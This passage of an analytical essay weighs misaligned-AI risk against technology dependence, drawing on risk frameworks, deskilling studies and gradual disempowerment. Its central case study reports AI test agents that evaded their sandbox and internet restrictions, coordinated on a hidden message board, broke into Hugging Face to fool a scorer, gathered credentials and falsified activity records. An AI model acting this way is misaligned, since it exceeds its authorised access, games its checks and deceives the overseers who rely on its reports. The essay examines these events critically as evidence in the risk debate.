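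A misaligned AI could also oppose recovery. Carlsmith contrasts it with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. After a blackout, repair crews may lack fuel, parts or working phones, but they do not face an opponent that undoes their repairs. An AI that needed control to reach its goal would have reason to undo them. Carlsmith thinks a better comparison is an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone. A laboratory that stored one could not rely on learning from its mistakes, and would need much higher safety standards than those for bridges or planes. He finds the safety record of real high-security laboratories and nuclear sites far from comforting.

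Finally, a misaligned AI could act in many places at once. Power grids on different continents are mostly separate, which limits how far a physical failure can spread. But software is easy to copy, and thousands of copies of one AI model may share the same unintended goal. This would be a common-cause failure of the kind Manheim worried about, and the copies might also work together.

Human enemies share some of these advantages. An army can bomb a power station again as soon as engineers have repaired it, and an ordinary computer virus can spread around the world in a day. So the three differences separate misaligned AI from storms and equipment faults more clearly than from war. To be worse than a human enemy, a misaligned AI would have to be considerably more capable than the people resisting it and maintain its own supply of electricity and computer chips, which currently depends on human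 workers.

### The Hugging Face incident

Thorstad noted in June 2026 that many examples of misdirected goals came from very simple systems and that none came close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. In July, far more capable systems broke into a real company.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program and bring back a piece of data as proof. Of these, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents were supposed to work separately and without the internet. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, they got around both restrictions and set up a shared message board. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models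 and datasets, ran programs on dozens of its servers, and took a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, and no human had told them to do any of this.

Two staff members of METR, an organization that tests AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

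The agents apparently broke into Hugging Face for a trivial reason, to cheat on a test. Within hours, they had found a way to produce the required data without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had produced the data, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the data was produced, and the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

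Several details fit Carlsmith's argument. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group, a small example of seeking power as a means to another goal. The agents also adapted when, in early July, before the attack, OpenAI's security team rebuilt an internal service they had overloaded. The rebuild happened to wipe out an earlier message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. All of this happened during testing, as in Carlsmith's "unintentional deployment".

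The agents could recognize a wrong action, but this did not reliably stop them from taking it. In July, one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another hesitated to run code on the company's servers, then went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO". Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". This mixed record weakens an argument Thorstad makes from an experiment with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. He told it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person a tumor to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a sign that language models understand human values well enough to avoid such disastrous readings of their instructions.

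AI agents' readiness to follow other agents is a problem for Carlsmith's hope that AI systems will keep each other in check. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. But those agents were stuck on the same test and sharing a chaotic message board, so their behavior is a poor guide to how a purpose-built monitoring system would behave.

### What the incident is evidence of

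None of this comes close to an attempt to rule the world. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. The agents did try to falsify records of what they had done, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But Greenblatt (2026), who helped carry out the *Brief independent investigation*, describes these attempts in a summary of it as small tests that were easy to notice. He adds that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

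This is only partly reassuring, because the argument for catastrophe requires only an AI system that will harm people while pursuing something else, not one that wants to harm them. The July agents did this on a small scale, which is good evidence that capable systems can pursue unintended goals and gain unauthorized access along the way. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat a determined effort to stop it, and almost no evidence that its control could be permanent. Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they stopped the test runs and locked away the main model involved.

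They could also have prevented much of the damage. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later tested some of them, the tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These are the company's own figures, and it had improved the monitor using what it learned from the incident. They suggest that ordinary precautions work quite well against systems like these when they are applied.

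In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the security problem in early July did not realize what this meant. OpenAI missed several such warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the company concluded its failure was one of alignment as much as security. A safety argument that relies on developers noticing trouble in time has to allow for missed warnings like these.

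Outsiders have limited knowledge of the behavior. The METR investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July, and relied on "often-unreliable" AI agents to help read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI thinks training encouraged the behavior, because complicated forms of cheating became more common during one training run and earned rewards. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish whether specific training runs cause this kind of misbehavior and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

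At the end of July, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, also disclosed that its systems had breached three outside organizations during badly configured evaluations. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably kept within its authorized limits in internal tests. This suggests that the problem persisted after the summer's repairs, but also shows that a developer caught it before release and accepted a delay. In its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as low. However, the company is judging its own product, and the rating applies to a current model, while the argument for catastrophe is mostly about later ones.

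### AI as a normal technology

By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people, companies and laws adapt slowly. They expect AI to spread about as slowly, especially where mistakes could kill. This would give people time to find and fix problems.

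They consider a catastrophe from misalignment speculative. Before anyone let an AI system make important decisions, they argue, it would have to prove itself on less important ones, and a system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail long before then. Developers can also use methods familiar from other dangerous technologies, such as limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it, and making sure it fails safely. On this view, intelligence alone does not give a system power, because people have to give it access and can refuse to.

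Testing systems on small decisions first would catch the agent with the bucket on its head, but it would be less useful against a system that behaved well until the stakes were high, the case that worries Carlsmith most. The July incident also showed that people don't always control access, because the agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. But the safeguards OpenAI wished it had used are much the same as the ones Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so both sides can cite the incident as support.

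In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of points on which they agreed with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances far more quickly than they expect. Both sides accepted that alignment was an unsolved problem. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could match or exceed people across the board, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and came into use in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon that might happen.

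*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) found a similar pattern after using AI models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists differed mostly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. But LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as they have for earlier technologies, with personal AI assistants blocking manipulative messages the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy answers that people can recover from a cybersecurity failure but would get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

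LeCun's expectation is reasonable for dangers that begin small and leave their victims able to respond, as the Hugging Face incident did. Yampolskiy's point applies only if a first failure could be large enough to prevent a response. No incident so far has been that large, but nobody would be discussing it if one had been. The record of recoverable failures is therefore weaker evidence for LeCun than it looks, although it shows that warnings can come first.

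### Human misuse comes first

Another objection is that people misusing AI are a more urgent danger than AI acting on its own. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do any harm a rogue AI might do, much earlier and more probably. They were answering a public statement, signed by many AI industry leaders, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In their view, the greatest risks in the history of technology have come from people who used it to gain wealth and power, and the leaders who signed were well placed to do the same. They argued that rules designed to prevent a rogue AI might entrench those leaders' companies. They also suspected that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a major scientific advance.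 If so, they argued, the harms that AI was already causing should come first.

This is a strong argument about what to do first, but a weaker one about which danger is greater, since a danger that arrives sooner may still be smaller. A criminal who attacks a power grid with an obedient AI needs food, money and allies, and other people can arrest him, bargain with him or outlive him. The effects of misuse could also be permanent, for example if a dictator used AI to make a regime impossible to overthrow, but that is a reason to rank both dangers highly rather than to rank misaligned AI low.

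The July incident is partly evidence against the objection, because it involved no criminal, and a capable AI system did serious unauthorized damage of its own accord only three years after the three authors wrote. It also partly supports the objection, because they worried about people who use AI negligently or recklessly too, and OpenAI ran powerful models without its usual safeguards after some of its staff had seen warning signs. The breach took both careless people and a misaligned system, so the two are not really competing explanations here.

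### What this view requires to be true

For misaligned AI to be a catastrophic risk, developers must build systems capable of overcoming organized human resistance, and some of those systems must have goals so far from what people intended that seizing power seems worthwhile. Safeguards must also fail, including any other AI systems that people use as guards. The July incident makes it easier to believe that unintended goals exist, but the other conditions still rest mostly on forecasts.

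To rank above technology dependence, misaligned AI must also be worse on the chosen measure. The case for this is strongest if the measure is the chance of permanent loss. It is weaker if the measure is expected deaths, because people could lose control of their future without dying. Anyone who ranks by deaths must also show that the AI system would kill people on a huge scale.

Even when the two risks are compared by their chance of permanent loss, the ranking depends on how well people would recover from a loss of industry. The invented figures for Risk A in the opening section were a 10% chance of the event within a century and permanent loss in 1% of cases, which together give a 0.1% chance of permanent loss. A 1% chance of a permanent AI takeover would be ten times as high. But if half of all industrial collapses were permanent, Risk A's chance of permanent loss would rise to 5%, and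 the AI risk would rank well below it.

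## Dependence as a weakness that enlarges other risks

The invented Risk A gave a loss of industry its own probability and death toll, as though it were an event like an asteroid impact. But something has to cut off the electricity, such as a solar storm, a war or a hostile AI system, and most lists of catastrophic risks already include these dangers. Some researchers therefore object to listing dependence beside them. They see it as a vulnerability that makes many hazards deadlier, which leaves open how much deadlier it makes them.

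### One overall risk with many contributors

Arnscheidt and colleagues complain that lists of "global catastrophic risks" usually confuse a risk with its hazard. They propose, as a rule of thumb, that humanity faces a single overall risk to which many things contribute. They divide these contributions into hazards, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk.

A hazard can come from outside human society, as an asteroid does, or from within it, as nuclear weapons, climate change and advanced AI do. Amplification occurs when a hazard does far more harm than its direct impact. In March 2021, for example, one container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost the world billions of dollars in trade. People's responses can amplify a hazard too. When food prices jump, governments that restrict exports usually push prices up further.

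A vulnerability exists before anything goes wrong, and amplification follows once something does. Lancaster's riverside substation was a vulnerability for decades, but amplification began only when its loss stopped the phones, taps and boilers.

Arnscheidt and colleagues picture the world as a ball resting in a valley. After a small shock it rolls back, but a large one can push it over a ridge into another valley, where society might no longer be able to feed most people. They admit that this greatly simplifies things. In this picture, dependence could add to the risk by lowering the ridge, so that a smaller shock is enough, or by making life in the next valley worse.

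Latent risk is a danger that stays dormant until conditions change. For example, if governments cooled the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, suddenly stopping the spraying could cause very rapid warming. Giving up an old technology can also create latent risk. Removing a town's last hand pump harms nobody unless the electric pumps fail.

### Why vulnerability may be growing

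In the framework, growing vulnerability has three sources: interconnection, loss of diversity and reliance on advanced technology. Arnscheidt and colleagues explain interconnection with a borrowed image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying the ladders together makes each one much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once.

Suppose each of a hundred separate ladders has a 1% chance of falling in a given year, and tying them together cuts the chance to 0.1%. The average loss drops from one ladder a year to one every ten years, but now all hundred fall at once, on average once in a thousand years, and anybody on the roof that day has no way down. Trade similarly lets one region's harvest make up for another's shortage, but it can also spread a disruption around the world.

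The world's food increasingly comes from a few staple grains, and a few companies and countries dominate production. This concentration raises output in normal years, but it leaves fewer alternatives if a crop fails, so a new crop disease could do more damage than if farmers grew many different staples.

The more people rely on a technology, the more its failure harms them. New crop varieties, fertilizer and machinery greatly increased harvests during the 20th century, and most people now need them to survive. Losing them would be far more serious than the shortage of car paint after the 2011 tsunami.

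Arnscheidt and colleagues acknowledge that all three trends also make people richer and help them absorb small shocks. Their evidence shows that the trends are real. It is reasonable to infer that the trends have made a global catastrophe more likely, but nobody has measured that effect.

### Sorting dangers by what they damage

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper first published in 2018, express the relationship as a formula:

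Risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

In their words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die." Exposure connects the two. An earthquake kills people in a city only if the city stands in an earthquake zone and has buildings that can collapse. Because the formula multiplies hazard, vulnerability and exposure, halving any one halves the risk, and reducing any one to zero removes it. Liu and colleagues list centralized, uniform national power grids as a vulnerability to solar flares.

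They use "boring apocalypse" to mean a collapse that happens slowly, through several weaknesses and perhaps without any spectacular hazard. If such collapses are possible, a government could prevent a nuclear war and a pandemic and still face a slow collapse a few decades later.

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues sort dangers by the critical systems they damage, how the damage spreads around the world, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. The critical systems range from physical and biological ones to food, health care and utilities. For instance, people might fail to deflect an asteroid, and its impact could raise dust that spreads through the atmosphere, blocks sunlight and ruins harvests.

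A huge volcanic eruption or a nuclear war could ruin harvests in the same way. A government that prepared for each separately might overlook food production that doesn't need sunlight, which could help in all three cases. Avin and colleagues' eight example scenarios include an attack with AI weapons but not loss of industry. They treat a long failure of water and electricity as a possible result of a catastrophe, which could then do more harm than the original disturbance.

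### Counting the same deaths twice

In an example with invented numbers, there is a 10% chance within a century of a solar storm that cuts off power across several countries for months. The storm would kill 100 million people. If the same countries had enough wells, stored food and local generators, it would kill only 1 million.

Analysts can record the 10 million expected deaths in several ways. One might put them all under "solar storms", since nobody would have died without the storm. Another might put 99% of them under "technology dependence", because working substitutes would have prevented them. Both are right, but a list that includes both entries would add up to almost 20 million expected deaths, about twice the real figure.

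Splitting the deaths equally between the storm and the dependence would correct the total but distort the ranking. Each would count for 5 million deaths, although preventing the storm would save 10 million lives on average and ending the dependence would save 9.9 million. When a disaster needs two causes, removing either one can prevent nearly all the deaths, so the benefits of removing each add up to more than the total harm.

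### How to score a risk factor

Public health has a similar problem, because a death from a heart attack may also be a death from smoking. Researchers therefore count deaths by disease and separately estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies this idea, which he took from his earlier work in global health, to existential risk. He calls something an existential risk factor if it raises the chance of an existential catastrophe without being one itself. His main example is war between great powers, which he thinks might account for as much as a tenth of all existential risk this century.

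Scoring technology dependence this way means estimating the total risk with and without it, then taking the difference. The following figures are also invented, and the totals ignore the small chance of two disasters in the same century.

| Hazard | Chance within a century | Expected deaths with today's dependence | Expected deaths with working substitutes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar storm | 10% | 10 million | 0.1 million | 9.9 million |
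| Pandemic | 10% | 30 million | 20 million | 10 million |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 100 million | 75 million | 25 million |
| Misaligned AI | 3% | 240 million | 240 million | 0 |
| Total | | 380 million | 335.1 million | 44.9 million |

Dependence scores 44.9 million, which is more than preventing every solar storm or every pandemic would save, but less than preventing nuclear war or misaligned AI would. We can therefore compare a vulnerability with a hazard by how much total risk would fall without each. The same subtraction works for the chance of permanent loss, though the ranking might be different.

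The zero in the AI row is based on the assumption that wells and stored food would be no help against a system able to kill everyone. If the system could instead succeed only by cutting off essential services, and substitutes would defeat it in a fifth of cases, those substitutes would save another 48 million lives on average. The score for dependence would then more than double, to about 93 million. The AI row therefore has the greatest influence on the result, even though its evidence is the weakest.

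The answer also depends on what "without dependence" means. It can't mean a world without modern technology, because most people could not be fed in one. Technology also protects people from many hazards. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 podcast interview, Ord says that humans lived only in Africa for about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years, when a change in that continent's climate might have threatened them all. Humans now live on many continents, grow more kinds of crops and have new technologies, which he thinks has made humanity more resilient to natural disasters. Compared with a world that lacked these things, dependence might even appear to save lives.

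A fairer comparison is with a society that has the same technology and also has substitutes that work when it fails. This comparison fits the definition of dependence, and a government could move toward such a society. The score then measures the lack of a backup rather than the overall value of technology.

### When the failure starts inside the system

In the examples so far, the harm began with something separate from the dependence, such as a storm or a war. But some failures start within the system. The worldwide computer outage of July 2024 began with a faulty software update, and the accidents that Perrow called "normal" can grow out of minor equipment faults without any attack. In such cases, dependence seems to create both the hazard and the vulnerability.

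The usual reply is that the software fault is itself the hazard, because Arnscheidt and colleagues use a definition of hazard that includes events arising inside society. Liu and colleagues also hold that a vulnerability needs a trigger to become a catastrophe, but they think the trigger could be trivial, or could be many small events that nobody noticed.

This is correct, but only by definition, because every failure has some immediate cause that can be called the hazard. The label is useful when a few hazards account for most of the danger, since people can then try to prevent them, but much less useful when almost anything could start the failure.

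Suppose, for example, that any of 50 minor faults could bring down a power grid, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. Together they give the grid about a 4.9% chance of failing. Fixing one of them lowers that only to 4.8%, whereas a design that kept small faults from spreading could remove most of the risk. Liu and colleagues quote a comparison by the historian Niall Ferguson, in which a single grain of sand makes a seemingly stable sandcastle fall in on itself. The castle's instability explains that collapse better than the grain does.

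Even a large hazard may cause a catastrophe only if the system it hits is already weak. *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) cites research suggesting that asteroids and volcanoes caused mass extinctions only where living communities had already lost resilience. Ecosystems are an imperfect guide to power grids and food supplies, but the research is a reason not to assume that the biggest shock explains most of the damage.

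### Whether the label changes any decision

Researchers disagree about whether to call AI a hazard, a vulnerability or a form of exposure. Arnscheidt and colleagues call advanced AI a hazard. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* lists misaligned AI in one table among the vulnerabilities that people create or keep on purpose. Another table lists AI as a form of exposure, and the text describes it as a technology that poses hazards. These labels describe the same danger in different ways, and no experiment could show which is right.

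The dispute would be only about words for a planner who had a complete version of the table above. She would not need the labels, because she could compare the cost of each measure with how far it reduces the total, whether it prevents a hazard or provides a substitute.

Few governments have such a table, and labels matter more to an official who works from a list of hazards. If she judged a program of wells and food stores only as protection against solar storms, she would count 9.9 million of the 44.9 million lives in the example, less than a quarter of the benefit, and might reject a program that was well worth its cost. Adding "technology dependence" to the list would draw attention to the program, but it would also make people more likely to count the same deaths twice.

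Even when a program helps against several hazards, its priority still depends on its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each hazard, as Avin and colleagues point out. A cheap measure against one probable disaster may do more good than an expensive one that helps slightly with five.

The label can also influence which remedies people consider, because they tend to think of preventing hazards and adapting to vulnerabilities. Liu and colleagues argue that too much attention to hazards leads people to neglect adaptation, though they don't propose to stop work on hazards. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh believe that research on sudden disasters need not compete with research on slow or cascading ones. That may be true of research, but a government can't spend the same dollar on both emergency wells and AI monitoring, so it still has to decide which does more good.

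### What this view requires to be true

Dependence on technology counts as an important weakness only if it makes several hazards substantially deadlier, even after allowing for the lives that technology saves. If it mattered only in a solar storm, an analyst could include it in the estimate for solar storms instead of treating it separately.

Most of the danger must also come from hazards people can name and estimate. If it came mostly from countless small faults in the systems themselves, the case for giving dependence its own entry would be much stronger.

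Dependence could be left off the list and still be at least as important as misaligned AI. A risk factor can add more to the total risk than many hazards do, and the one in the example outranked two of the four hazards. To show that dependence ranks below misaligned AI, someone would have to estimate how much risk would remain without dependence and how much would remain without misaligned AI.

Finally, the hazards must be about as likely with dependence as without it. In the table, the availability of substitutes changes the number of deaths but not the probability of any hazard. That is reasonable for solar storms, which happen with or without power grids. It is less reasonable for war, because an enemy has more to gain from attacking a grid that people can't live without. It may be wrong for AI if relying on AI systems makes it easier for them to take control.

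## How reliance on AI joins the two risks

The invented figures in the previous section's table were based on the assumption that misaligned AI is just as dangerous to a society that depends heavily on technology as to one with working substitutes. That would be wrong if AI became a technology people could not do without. A society that needed AI systems to run its water supply and payments would hesitate to switch off a misaligned one, and would also be in serious trouble if those systems merely broke down. On this view, it makes little sense to rank dependence and misaligned AI separately, because growing reliance on AI increases both risks.

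Suppose a water company buys an AI system to advise the engineers who run its pumps. The advice is good, so after a few years the company lets the system run the pumps itself and stops replacing engineers who retire. Most other water companies in the country buy the same system. Then the system starts making dangerous mistakes. Switching it off would leave a city without water, because the remaining engineers have never run the pumps by hand and the neighboring companies, which have the same problem, cannot lend anybody.

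At that point it makes little difference whether the cause is a programming error or an unintended goal. The company is stuck because it has lost the skills to work without the system, everyone who might have helped uses the same system, and it would lose too much by turning it off.

### Losing the people who could do the work

Workers may get worse at a task they no longer practice, but an institution can also lose capacity by cutting staff, even if the remaining workers keep their skills. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with nearly 106,000 participants. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each scan. It also cut the reading workload by 44%. Hospitals have good reason to want these results. But a screening service that reduced its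 staff to match would have enough readers for only 56% of the old workload, so it could not return to the old method if the AI failed.

The loss of human skills can begin before AI can do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A student who expects AI to read scans in ten years has less reason to train as a radiologist, and a hospital has less reason to pay for the training. If enough people think this way, there will be a shortage of radiologists, and the hospital will need the AI whether or not it is ready.

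The best-known evidence that individuals lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* that compared colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced it with those done without AI afterwards. It covered 19 experienced doctors and, according to Sánchez, 1,443 procedures. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, gives the fall a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true loss could be small or large.

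Because the study was observational, something other than AI may have caused the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the main criticisms. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor is likely to find, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to explain if the doctors had lost skill.

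Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
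|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Individually, six of the doctors got worse, five improved and two stayed about the same.

The two results may not conflict. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI on other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors work unaided again. A modest lasting loss would also fit both sets of data. In Norway, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times their earlier odds, while the range in Budzyń's study (for adenomas) was 0.53 to 0.89. The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. The AI never helped its experienced doctors, so they may not have relied on it much, and three of the less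 experienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final stage.

Budzyń's result is more relevant to a sudden failure, because people would still be in the habit of using AI when it stopped. If a failure lasted months, the Norwegian result would be more relevant and more reassuring, as long as the people who once had the skill were still at work.

People who never learned a skill cannot recover it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice programmers. Those with access to AI understood the code less well, were worse at reading it and finding errors, and were not significantly faster. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Systems that guide learners without giving them the answer can prevent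 the loss, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), but researchers have not yet shown that such systems leave people more skilled than practice without AI does.

All this evidence is thin. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to compare how well people do after losing their AI with how well they would have done if they had never had it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) sets out a method for estimating the difference and calls the evidence on deskilling "nascent".

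### One model behind many services

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, because training them is extremely expensive. Other companies build products on those models. A bank, a hospital and a delivery firm that use different products may therefore rely on the same model, much as the carmakers relied on the same pigment factory.

When many products rely on the same AI model, a software bug, security hole or unintended goal in that model can affect all of them at once. A complete outage would be obvious, but people might take longer to notice if the model gave every customer slightly wrong advice, because anyone comparing two products would find that they agreed.

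In June 2026, a government order had a similar effect. Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model on 9 June. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on it, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of its safeguards against misuse for hacking. The government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic also suspended Mythos 5, a more capable model open to far fewer customers. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

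Customers could normally reach Fable 5 through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A firm with contracts at all three cloud companies might have thought it had two backups, but the suspension removed the model from all three. One country's order also cut off users everywhere, which a fault in one country's power grid could not have done.

The suspension was, however, a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, too short for anyone to have dismissed staff or forgotten how to work without it. Users could also turn to other models for much of the same work. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 Worldwide As US Lifts Export Controls* reports Anthropic's claim that its older Claude Opus 4.8 and two competitors' models could find the same software weaknesses that had worried the government. The episode is good evidence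 that one decision can take a model away from all its users, but it does little to show that they would be helpless without it.

### When switching off costs too much

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, warn that AI systems may become part of vital infrastructure such as power grids. Many people might then oppose making these systems easy to turn off, because a grid that could lose its controller at any moment would be less reliable.

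Even a careful operator might reasonably wait too long to switch off an AI system. Suppose the water company gets a warning that its system may be dangerously faulty. There is a 5% chance that the warning is right, in which case leaving the system on will do $1 billion of harm, so the expected cost of leaving it on is $50 million. If the company still has engineers who can run the pumps by hand, switching off might cost $1 million, so it should do so at once. If it has no such engineers and switching off would cost $200 million, leaving the system on costs less on average until the chance of a fault exceeds 20%.

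If the company would bear only $250 million of the harm, its owners would save money by waiting to switch off until the chance reached 80%. If every water company had received the same warning about the same system, switching off would cost even more, because none of them could supply another's customers. Lost skills and shared models both make switching off more expensive.

Reliance on AI matters more when the system is misaligned than when it is broken, because a misaligned system might try to make itself hard to replace. It could do this by recommending equipment that people could not run without it, and would not need to attack anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI systems could become hard to replace even without such a plan, if companies keep buying the systems that work best and those systems are also the hardest to remove.

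The Fable 5 case shows that a government can still have a leading model switched off quickly. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*, a report on The Geek, a small Russian technology site. OpenAI also stopped its agents soon after it understood what they had done to Hugging Face, but those were test runs, and no customer was waiting for the results.

There are signs that widespread use makes people more reluctant to withdraw a model. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* reports that Anthropic obeyed the order but objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The company's main complaint was that the security problem was narrow, but it also treated the number of people with access as a reason against a recall. This argument will become stronger as people build their work around such models. The government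 approved the return of Mythos 5 to a group of US organizations on 26 June, before Fable 5 came back. The Tech Portal says the organizations with access are involved in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

### Four accounts of where this leads

Kulveit and colleagues start from the opposite dependence, that of companies and governments on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, wages have made up around 60% of national income for over a century, and household spending makes up about 70% of the economy. This dependence means that companies and governments have to give people some of what they want, and even a dictator has to keep his soldiers willing to obey.

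If AI systems did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less, and people would need AI more. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. They call the process gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society as AI systems take over the work and decisions that gave it to them.

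Reliance on AI can grow without anyone planning it, because a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Attempts to fix the problem in one part of society may shift it to another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

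In the milder version, people stay rich but have little say in what happens. In the more severe version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy stops maintaining the infrastructure and supply chains that keep people alive. For a household, this would be much like a loss of industry, though the power stations would still be running. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent and could end in extinction.

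Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about people losing their abilities than about people no longer being needed. They describe people gradually handing more tasks to AI for convenience, until they have little reason to learn anything difficult. They call the result "enfeeblement", meaning that people no longer understand how their civilization works and rely on AI completely. An enfeebled population might still have the legal right to give orders but not know which orders to give. In Kulveit's account, by contrast, a country full of brilliant engineers could be powerless because nobody needed to hire them.

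Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two paths to catastrophe. On the "decisive" path, a misaligned system far more capable than people causes a sudden disaster. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over time, until it can't recover from a shock it might once have survived.

Her example of the accumulative path is set in 2040, when fake news reports, mass surveillance and unemployment have already worn down people's trust in each other and in their governments. Attackers then use AI to hit power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets, and people riot. Governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In this example, AI is used to carry out the attack and is also responsible for much of the weakness that makes the attack so destructive.

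Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the world is now far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That is a good reason to think a collapse could be global, but it doesn't establish that the survivors couldn't rebuild.

*The Big AI Risk We're Not Talking About*, an essay from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center in the United States, predicts "human domestication" rather than extinction. The essay argues that an AI system that wanted to survive would need people to pay the server bills and keep squirrels from chewing through the cables. It would therefore do better to reward human allies, and people might end up like wolves that became pets. Most would live comfortably, while a minority would lose access to services such as banks and flights. Lawmakers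 would be unable to "kill AI" because, as with highways, too many people would benefit from it.

These accounts differ in how much they need misaligned AI:

| Account | What people lose | Does it need misaligned AI? |
|---|---|---|
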